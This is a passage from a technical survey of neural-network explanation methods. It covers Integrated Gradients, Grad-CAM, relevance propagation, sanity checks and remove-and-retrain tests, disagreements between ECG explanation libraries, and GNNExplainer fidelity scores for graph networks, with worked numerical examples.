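Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to the first input and 0 to the second, because the first is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

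The baseline for images is usually black, and the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this baseline blindness and give the example of a dark ski mask, which gets little attribution even when the network classifies the picture as a ski mask.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

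A convolutional layer produces a stack of *feature maps*, small grids that record how strongly each of its filters responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps from the last convolutional layer. They expected this layer to offer the best compromise, because its filters respond to object parts rather than simple lines, and the layers after it lose track of position. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map k a weight for the class c, and then adds up the weighted maps:

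αₖ = average over all positions of ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏ

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here yᶜ is the class's score and Aᵏ is the feature map. Suppose one filter responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.3. Where the first map is 4 and the second is 0, the heat map is 2. Where the first is 0 and the second is 5, the sum is −1.5, and ReLU turns it into 0. The heat map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class. It is also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells on the networks Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues used, and the software enlarges it to cover the picture.

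Layer-wise relevance propagation needs the most access of the four methods, because it uses the weights and activations of every layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to break a prediction down into the contributions of single pixels. It starts with the class's score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the shares in every layer should add up to the original score. The basic rule is

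Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to it. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, so the two neurons would receive 240 and −232. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the sum. With ε = 1, the neurons receive about 21.8 and −21.1, although these no longer add up to 8. Different types of layer usually get different rules. For a classifier of tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε-rule for the fully connected layer at the end and the αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, for the convolutional layers. Because these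 rules have to be chosen, two libraries can implement relevance propagation differently, as the next section shows for heart recordings.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different attributions to two networks whose outputs are the same for every input. Gradients and Integrated Gradients always give such networks the same attributions, because they depend only on the function that the network computes. The difference is a fault if the explanation is meant to describe the relation between inputs and outputs. It may not be if the explanation is meant to describe how a network reaches its output, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

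### What changed with transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches in attention layers. It may have no convolutional layer near its output and often replaces ReLU with other functions. When Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 explanation methods on a convolutional network and a transformer, three, including a variant of Grad-CAM, could run only on the convolutional network.

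| Method | What it needs from the network | What changes for a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A score that is differentiable with respect to the pixels | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, plus a baseline | Nothing |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps from a convolutional layer | Someone must choose a layer and arrange its patches in a grid |
| Relevance propagation | Weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each type of layer | Attention layers need new rules |

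Relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers because its basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, while attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Attention rollout, one of the methods designed for transformers, combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much information flows from each patch to the output. But these weights are the same whichever class the user asks about, so rollout cannot show why the network preferred one class to another.

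Tests also had to change for transformers. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) describes a test for a transformer with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The test removes whole patches instead of pixels because the explanation methods in the study also work on patches.

### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a heat map that stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers cannot be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and randomized its layers in 17 stages, starting at the output. After each stage they drew new heat maps and compared them with the originals,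 using rank correlations between pixels and measures of visual similarity. They did the same for smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

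The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure of similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the sizes of the attributions still correlated with the originals. But when the comparison included their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues trace the outline to the step in which the method multiplies by the input, since multiplying a picture of a bird by random numbers can leave the bird visible.

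In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks fitted over 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave different maps than they did for a properly trained network. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, and Integrated Gradients still showed its shape.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using any model. They show why the resemblance arises in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are switched on. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but both change at an edge. A map from an untrained network can therefore show the outline of an object.

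Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that coloured each pixel using an arbitrary function of the model's weights would pass without explaining anything. Developers of new methods still use the test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heat maps of a transformer designed to be interpretable changed greatly when its layers were randomized.

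*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on methods that fail the test, arguing that the result depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains a single object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both outline it. The study instead used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the correct object in these pictures, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The study concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

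Other evidence still counts against Guided Backprop. Selvaraju and colleagues had already shown that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical on a photograph containing both animals. Kavak and Wachinger measured this effect by using each method to explain a second, randomly chosen class. On a scale where 1 means the map did not change, Guided Backprop scored 0.98, compared with 0.61 for Integrated Gradients and 0.48 for plain gradients. These findings are compatible with the 2021 study because Guided Backprop can show which objects a network responds to, but does not reliably show which class they support.

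### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a heat map is to remove or add pixels in the order it ranks them and see how the classifier's score changes. The *deletion* test removes the most important pixels first and averages the score along the way, so a lower average is better. The *insertion* test starts with an empty picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher average is better. These tests are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, for a whole ranking of pixels.

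A photograph full of grey holes is an *out-of-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data. The network's score for it may fall because the evidence is gone or because the damage disrupts the network's processing. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017, and it was one reason they justified Integrated Gradients with axioms instead of experiments.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much replacing pixels affects a classifier's accuracy. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks they trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and most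 of the fall occurred because the original network had not been trained on such photographs.

Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The more it falls, the better the heat maps.

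Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, and began removing informative ones.

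They then tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. This test and a related one that kept the most important pixels required 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal, and they did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both methods compute heat maps for many noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those maps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

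### Whether retraining tests the right model

ROAR retrains the network so that the damaged pictures are familiar to it, but the retrained network is not the one the heat map was meant to explain. Suppose a network recognises ships only by the water around them. A faithful heat map would highlight the water. When ROAR removes the water and retrains, the new network learns to recognise hulls instead, so its accuracy hardly falls. ROAR would then score a correct explanation poorly.

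Hooker and colleagues answer that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They accept that accuracy may not fall when the image contains the same information elsewhere, so they test several levels of removal and expect a sharp fall once the last copy is gone. This answer works for some comparisons but not for the ship, because the heat map correctly ranks the hull low and the hull is therefore among the last things removed. ROAR measures how much information about the label the highlighted regions contain, which can differ from the information a particular network uses.

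Another objection is that these tests can favour blurry heat maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better than a more detailed method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and that smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in ROAD, a related test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours instead of retraining.

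A plausible cause of the bias is that a network can often infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but cannot do this for a large solid region. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the picture. The bias does not explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random, which scatters them as much as possible. The grey pixels may have traced the outline of the object, and the retrained networks may have learned to use the outline.

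*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found the same poor result for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and concluded that methods that satisfy axioms such as completeness still need experimental tests. The study left out ImageNet because testing eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, would take 120 rounds of training.

Another solution is to train the original model on damaged inputs from the start, so that the test and the explanation concern the same model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs with such changes. The study concerns text, but the idea applies equally to images with missing patches. It does not help with the many existing classifiers that were not trained on such images.

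### Better baselines and unified scores

Out-of-distribution inputs affect explanations as well as tests. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients computes gradients on a series of darkened pictures, and those gradients may be unreliable. Several groups have tried to avoid this by using image generators to find a curved path through more realistic pictures. Kavak and Wachinger point out that these methods change the baseline as well as the path, because the generators start from random noise instead of a black picture.

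They tested the two changes separately on three data sets, using nine measures. With a diffusion model as the generator, straightening the path while keeping its end points improved results in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened them in 3. With the other type of generator, it improved results in 10 and worsened them in 13. A straight line from a single random-noise picture, without any generator, beat the diffusion model's path in 40 of the 48 comparisons and never did worse. Averaging over 16 noise pictures was the best of all 15 methods on seven of the nine measures. It scored 0.09 on the deletion test, compared with 0.26 for a black baseline.

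These results suggest that much of the weakness of Integrated Gradients came from the black baseline. However, the deletion score comes from a network that was not retrained. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the removed pixels with the average colour, which they say avoids out-of-distribution artefacts, but Hooker and colleagues also used the average colour, and accuracy still fell to 0.5% without retraining. Comparing the baselines on a network trained on damaged pictures would therefore be more convincing.

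The deletion test is also weak when a network is very confident. With the usual S-shaped conversion from raw score to probability, removing evidence that lowers a class's score from 12 to 6 only lowers its probability from 0.99999 to 0.998. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that this saturation confounds the deletion test for detectors of faked images. It replaces the test with one based on the ranking of regions, and finds that heat maps are more faithful when the detector performs better.

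Other work tries to satisfy many measures at once. *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, ICLR 2026) puts ten faithfulness measures into a common mathematical form. Four of them compare the sum of the removed features' attributions with the change in the output, and the other six, including deletion and insertion, use only the ranking of the features. An earlier version, *DeepFaith* (2025), proves that an attribution method would be optimal on all ten if it achieved the highest possible correlation between summed attributions and output changes for every input and every collection of removals.

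The proof assumes that such a method exists, but for many models none does. Suppose a cat classifier gives 2 points for a tail and 3 points for at least one visible eye. Removing the tail lowers the score by 2 and removing the left eye doesn't change it, so the tail must get a higher attribution than the left eye. But removing the tail and the right eye lowers the score by 2, while removing both eyes lowers it by 3, so the left eye must get a higher attribution than the tail. No list of numbers can meet both requirements, just as none could fit the "and" and "or" models exactly.

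Guo and colleagues train a second neural network to produce approximate explanations. It learns from the heat maps of existing methods, after a program has removed near-duplicates and those that score badly on any of the ten measures. It also learns to make its attributions correlate with changes in the classifier's output. Its explanations ranked best overall on the ten measures across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. But the program used the same measures to filter the training examples, so the ranking is not an independent test of faithfulness.

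Once trained, the second network produces explanations without access to the classifier. This makes it fast, but its heat maps would stay the same if someone randomized the classifier's weights. Guo and colleagues could reasonably answer that their network explains one fixed classifier and needs retraining if the classifier changes. A user would still need a way to check that the network matches the classifier.

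Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a single score that also takes account of the size of the highlighted region. They call it Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI:

MSI = ½ [(S − C) + (S̄ − H̄)] − P

A threshold, such as 0.5, divides the heat map into highlighted pixels and the rest. S is the classifier's accuracy when it receives only the highlighted pixels, and C is its accuracy when it receives only the rest. S̄ and H̄ are average accuracies over higher thresholds. For S̄, the classifier receives only the pixels above each threshold, and for H̄, it receives only the other highlighted pixels. P is the proportion of the picture that is highlighted.

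The penalty P can change scores greatly. In one example, two heat maps for the same digit highlighted 25% and 89% of the picture. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986 and their deletion scores were both 0.118, but their MSI scores were 0.617 and −0.019. Singh and colleagues consider the MSI result closer to human intuition, because the larger map includes areas that the classifier clearly does not use. But the penalty would also lower the score of a faithful map if the classifier does use most of the picture, for example to recognise forests by their texture. To that extent, MSI rewards plausibility. It also still has the out-of-distribution problem, because it runs an unchanged classifier on pictures with missing pixels.

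Singh and colleagues also train a small network to produce heat maps that score well on MSI. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional classifier, its maps scored 0.007 on MSI and Grad-CAM's scored −0.225, but Grad-CAM did better on deletion, with 0.384 against 0.581. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two measures to pictures in which any one of several regions is enough for a correct answer. Grad-CAM did much worse on a vision transformer, scoring 0.340 on insertion and 0.774 on deletion. The transformer was therefore more accurate on average while Grad-CAM's top pixels were being removed than while they were being added.

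The small network learns to highlight regions from which the classifier can predict the true label. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, this training favours the parts of the picture that support "cat", although a developer diagnosing the mistake needs to see the parts that led to "dog".

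## Heart recordings: one method, two software libraries, different explanations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a time series, which is a sequence of measurements (here, voltages) in time order. A standard ECG has 12 channels, called leads, which measure the same heartbeats from different positions. An attribution for a network that takes ECGs as input gives a number to every voltage in every lead, and software usually draws these numbers as a heat map along the curves.

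Unlike relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients leaves a programmer few choices, because its formula has only one correct answer for a given network, score, input and baseline. But in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) got very different explanations of the same ECGs from two libraries' versions of the method.

### The comparison

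Peter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault that delays the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. In lead V1, the block typically produces two upward peaks with a dip between them, like a letter M. Their data set contained 3,316 recordings from the public PTB-XL collection, half affected and half healthy. They used 80% for training and 10% for testing, and the network classified 96.98% of the test recordings correctly.

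They then explained its predictions with TSInterpret, which runs Captum's version of Integrated Gradients, and with SIGN-XAI2, which runs Zennit's version. Zennit is a PyTorch library for methods such as relevance propagation, and works by overwriting the gradients that PyTorch computes, according to SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started*. Both programs used 50 steps and a baseline of zeros, which is a flat line.

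Peter and colleagues compared the results on 443 test recordings. The average rank correlation was −0.14, on a scale where 1 means that both versions rank the voltages in the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. No recording had a correlation above 0.5. Peter and colleagues also took the top 5% of points from each version and divided the number of points in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.26, which means the two versions shared about two fifths of their top points. Two random selections would score about 0.03.

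The overlap in the most important points is probably a better measure of how much the versions disagree than rank correlation, which counts every point equally, including the nearly flat stretches between heartbeats, where the order of tiny attributions matters little. But the two programs share only two fifths of those most important points, which is still poor agreement for programs that are supposed to compute the same thing.

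The paper doesn't explain why its number of test recordings differs from 10% of 3,316, which is about 332. This casts little doubt on the comparison, since both programs explained the same network on the same recordings.

Four other methods gave identical results across libraries when the settings matched: plain gradients, Feature Ablation, Occlusion and Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backprop). Only plain gradients and Occlusion are available in both TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, so the other two comparisons must have involved other pairs of libraries. Peter and colleagues left out methods whose settings or supporting software differed. They stress that their results show explanations can depend on the library, but not how often this happens.

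### What the M-shaped pattern can show

For one recording, Peter and colleagues plotted both explanations of lead V1. Only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern. This matches what cardiologists look for, which is evidence that Zennit's explanation is plausible, but not that it is more faithful than Captum's. The network learned from labelled recordings and may use a different feature to tell the two groups apart, such as one in lead V6, where the condition also leaves characteristic signs. If so, a faithful explanation would not highlight the M.

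The plot also shows only one example. The results for all 443 recordings measure how much the versions disagree, not how often each one highlights the M. Two of the paper's authors, Gumpfer and Hannig, also wrote the paper behind SIGN-XAI-2. This doesn't affect the measured disagreement, but it is another reason to want a test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a picture.

### Checking the sum

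Completeness provides such a test. Suppose the network's score for the block is 4.2 on a recording and −1.3 on a flat line. The attributions for all the voltages in all 12 leads must then add up to 5.5. To check this, a user only needs to run the network on both inputs and compare the difference in scores with the total.

Captum can report the difference between the two numbers, but this option is off by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation. In an example with a small network, Captum reports differences of less than one millionth. If the difference is large, Captum's PyPI page suggests using more steps. Zennit's documentation describes no equivalent option, though a programmer could write the check in a few lines.

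If the total stayed wrong however many steps the program took, the program would not be computing Integrated Gradients for that score. A correct total would not prove that the program was correct, since a faulty program that gave all 5.5 points to the first voltage would also pass. Peter and colleagues do not report checking the totals or say which versions of Captum and Zennit they used. No one appears to have published the check for their network, so it is unknown which of the two explanations, if either, is correct.

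### What could cause the gap

The last step of Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by the distance from the baseline to the input. Captum's source code does this by default but has an option to turn it off. innsight, a library for the R programming language, has a similar option. Zennit's documentation describes its result as "the path integral of the gradients" and does not mention the multiplication. Zennit's code may still include this step, but if it doesn't, the omission could explain the gap.

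A model with three voltages shows how much the step matters. Suppose its score is twice the first peak, minus twice the dip, plus the second peak. The score of a flat line is 0, and the gradients are the same everywhere:

| | First peak | Dip | Second peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | |
| Average gradient | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient × voltage | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

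The model's score is 3.1, so only the last row passes the check. The two rows also rank the voltages in opposite orders. The dip ranks last without the multiplication but first with it, because its voltage and average gradient are both negative and their product is positive. ECG voltages fall below zero in many places, so omitting the multiplication would change many signs. The average gradient is still useful for showing how strongly the score responds to each voltage along the path, but it is not a share of the score.

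A missing multiplication would also fit the finding that plain gradients matched, because plain gradients don't include this step. In that case the Captum version would be correct, and the explanation that looked right to a cardiologist would not be Integrated Gradients.

Two of Zennit's settings are other possible causes. By default, it weights the gradients by the model's own outputs, according to its *Using Attributors* page. The attributions would then add up to half the change in the squared outputs, even with the multiplication. For a single output that rises from 0 to 4, the total would be 8 instead of 4. Zennit can also combine Integrated Gradients with the rules of relevance propagation, which replace the true gradients with modified ones. Either setting would normally have changed the plain gradients too. Those matched, so both causes are less likely, provided that Peter and colleagues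 used the same settings throughout.

The libraries may also use different points along the path. Captum defaults to Gauss-Legendre integration, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. With 50 steps, using different points should usually cause small differences, not a negative correlation.

Software that calls these libraries can add its own errors. Quantus, a toolkit for scoring explanations, can call either Captum or Zennit. One cell in Quantus' *Tutorial Explore Explanation Wrappers* is meant to show Zennit's Integrated Gradients, but the code stores "zennit" in a variable and never passes it to the function that computes the explanation. The output includes a warning that the function will produce a plain gradient, and another from Captum's code. The tutorial still draws a heat map, so a reader who skipped the warnings would attribute it to the wrong method and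 library.

### A discrepancy with a known answer

The faulty program is easier to find when the correct explanation is known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on small, hand-built networks and found a discrepancy in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. This method compares each neuron's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline, and passes the differences back through the network.

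One of their networks computes a raw score for each class and then applies softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Lee and colleagues included some features that add the same amount to every class's score. These features cannot affect the probabilities, so their correct attribution is zero. The measure of error was the average squared attribution these features received.

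With Captum's default settings, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 over five versions of the network. The other methods, including Integrated Gradients, had an error of 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalization step. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the raw scores and then normalizing, which means subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. If a feature adds 5 to every score, its contribution to each class becomes 0. Captum normalized only when the user explained the probabilities, not the raw scores. Explaining the raw scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalization reduced it to 0.000.

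On a trained network for the same task, DeepLIFT's error with the default settings was only 0.002, so testing only trained networks could have missed the problem. The softmax rule in Captum's currently published source code has no normalization step, so the discrepancy seems to be gone. The code also does not normalize contributions to the raw scores, so users who want this have to do it themselves.

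### Libraries made mostly for other data

Peter and colleagues' comparison was part of a survey of software for explaining time-series classifiers. In December 2025, they searched GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, and found 589 projects. Six libraries remained after they removed projects that were little used or did not claim to support time series, among other exclusions. An earlier survey by Le and colleagues found only one such library as of 2022.

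| Library | Explanation methods | Methods made for time series | Evaluation metrics | Metrics made for time series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Many of these overlap. For example, XTSC-Bench takes its methods from TSInterpret and its metrics from Quantus. Without duplicates, there are 51 methods and 52 metrics. Sixteen of the methods were made for time series, but only two of the metrics were. The search covered only GitHub, so it may have missed software published elsewhere.

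Most of the other methods and metrics will run on an ECG, but their assumptions may not hold. Many tests blank out features one by one, as if each contributed independently. But neighbouring voltages in an ECG are closely related, and setting one to zero in the middle of a peak creates a spike that no heart would produce. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem. Jang and colleagues point out that its path ignores relationships over time and passes through out-of-distribution inputs.

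Removing several points at once can also hide their effects. Suppose one voltage raises the score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so it could look as if neither matters. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found that existing metrics for time series let opposing contributions cancel out in this way. They propose metrics that avoid this, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did better on them than more recent methods.

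The two metrics made for time series, Mask Information and Mask Entropy, compare an explanation with a known correct one. But in the six libraries, every data set that comes with correct explanations is artificial, so neither metric can show which explanation of a real ECG is faithful.

The libraries' metrics can have the same naming problem as their methods. Both time_interpret and Quantus have a metric called "sufficiency", but the two metrics are different measures from different papers. Only one metric, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, was available in two separate versions, and these agreed. Peter and colleagues therefore had little chance to find discrepancies in the metrics, although Le and colleagues had found large ones.

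A heat map of an ECG also cannot show whether the network needs two signs together (the "and" model) or treats each as sufficient (the "or" model). For example, signs of right bundle branch block appear in leads V1 and V6, and a heat map can highlight both in either case.

### When the explanation is readable only as frequencies

Cardiologists can read an ECG directly, but few people could recognise a word from a plot of its sound wave. To illustrate this, Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell female from male speakers, using 1,200 recordings of people saying "nine" in English. It classified every test recording correctly. They then explained its predictions for one woman and one man.

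They used DFT-LRP, which combines relevance propagation with the Fourier transform, a way of rewriting a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The conversion from frequencies back to the sound wave can act as an extra layer in front of the network. Adding this layer doesn't change the network's output, and relevance propagation continues through it to score each frequency.

The points highlighted on the sound wave were scattered over its peaks and troughs in no pattern that a person could interpret. When the same prediction was explained by frequency, the result was readable: the highest scores fell in the normal range for the speaker's basic pitch, roughly 90 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women. DFT-LRP was the only one of the 51 methods that could produce this frequency explanation.

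Peter and colleagues call these ranges the ground truth. But as with the M-shaped pattern, the match is evidence only that the explanation is plausible, because the network might have used higher overtones instead.

A more direct test would be to filter out the frequencies with the highest scores and check whether the network's answer changes. The result would be hard to interpret, because removing one frequency alters the sound wave at nearly every moment and may produce an input unlike the network's training data. None of the 52 metrics was designed for frequency-based explanations.

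*Time series saliency maps* (2026) extends Integrated Gradients to frequencies while keeping completeness, so the same sum check applies. In one case study, a model estimates heart rate from a wearable sensor, and the attributions show whether an estimate relies on the frequency of the heartbeat or on interference.

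## Graph neural networks: models built to explain themselves

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Pixels and voltages have fixed positions, but atoms have no natural order, and the important information is which ones are joined. Graph neural networks are models for this kind of data, which also includes social networks and power grids.

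A common practice task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning it causes mutations in bacteria. The network starts with a short list of numbers for each atom, recording which element it is. In each layer, the network updates every atom's numbers by combining messages from the atoms bonded to it. Suppose a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms) is attached to a ring of carbon atoms. After one layer, the nitrogen's numbers reflect the two oxygens. After two layers, the numbers of the carbon bonded to the nitrogen reflect them too. At the end, the network combines the numbers of all the atoms and converts the result into a probability that the molecule is mutagenic.

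A list of scores for atoms would poorly explain a prediction that depends on a nitro group, because a molecule can contain a nitrogen and two oxygens that are not bonded to each other and so do not form the group. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that the explanation has to be a subgraph, a set of nodes together with the edges between them, rather than a saliency map. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) notes that an edge sometimes matters only because another path completes a ring with it, so a sum of separate contributions cannot describe its role.

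### GNNExplainer's edge mask

GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues proposed, looks for a small subgraph G_S that tells as much as possible about the network's prediction Y:

maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

MI stands for mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant for a trained network, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the network least uncertain when it receives nothing else. A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion possible sets of bonds, too many to try one by one. GNNExplainer therefore gives each bond a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along it, and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. In outline, it minimises

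−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)) + α × (sum of the mask values) + β × (entropy of the mask values)

Here ŷ is the network's original prediction and A is the table of which atoms are bonded. M holds the numbers the program adjusts, σ maps them to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each bond by its mask value. The α term keeps the subgraph small, and the β term pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 with all 30 bonds and 0.90 with only the three bonds of the nitro group. With α = 0.01, the total is about 0.35 for the whole molecule and 0.14 for the nitro group, so the nitro group is the better explanation by this measure. The program then discards the bonds with low mask values.

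Ying and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works on any graph network that passes messages. But the method needs gradients from inside the network as well as its outputs. It also runs the network on molecules with half-strength bonds, which fall outside the network's training distribution.

GNNExplainer was tested on artificial graphs with planted patterns. One consisted of 80 five-node "houses" attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and the network had to predict each node's position in a house. GNNExplainer identified the planted edges more accurately than gradients or attention weights, by 17.1% on average and by 43.0% on the hardest task. On real molecules, it highlighted carbon rings and nitro groups, which chemists associate with mutations. As with the M-shaped pattern in heart recordings, though, a match with planted patterns or chemists' knowledge does not prove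 that the network used those features.

PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph networks, includes GNNExplainer. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares seven of the library's explanation methods. Five of them, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, come from Captum and were not designed for graphs.

### Fidelity scores

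Researchers usually test a subgraph R with two fidelity scores, the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Fid+ is the absolute change in the prediction's probability when R is removed, and Fid− is the absolute change when only R is kept. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. The "robust" versions, RFid+ and RFid−, are computed by deleting random edges from R and from the rest of the graph, respectively, instead of removing either part entirely. Other tests replace the rest of the graph with part of a different graph.

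Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that these scores are not interchangeable. They proved that, for some networks and graphs, changing which alterations a test allows can move an explanation's score across the whole scale. In an experiment with three networks, one set of alterations gave sufficiency scores of 81, 78 and 65, and another gave 82, 84 and 73, which reversed the order of the top two. The gaps between the top two are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

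They also found that Fid+ and RFid+ don't penalize explanations for including useless edges. Suppose an explanation contains one edge that matters, and RFid+ deletes each edge with a probability of 30%. The important edge is deleted 30% of the time, whether the explanation contains one useless edge or 50. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges instead. With one deletion, the chance of removing the important edge is 1/2 in an explanation of two edges and 1/10 in an explanation of ten. They tested RFid+ and their own score on explanations containing the top 30% and the top 90% of a network's edges. RFid+ was 18 for the short explanations and 21 for the long ones, while their score fell from 54 to 34.

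Perfect faithfulness is not always a useful goal, because a useful explanation has to leave out some small effects. Many graph networks are designed to be injective, which means that different neighbourhoods always produce different internal numbers. When such a network makes a prediction about a molecule, every atom has at least a tiny effect on the output. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that the only strictly faithful explanation of that prediction is the whole molecule.

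### Rudin's case for interpretable models

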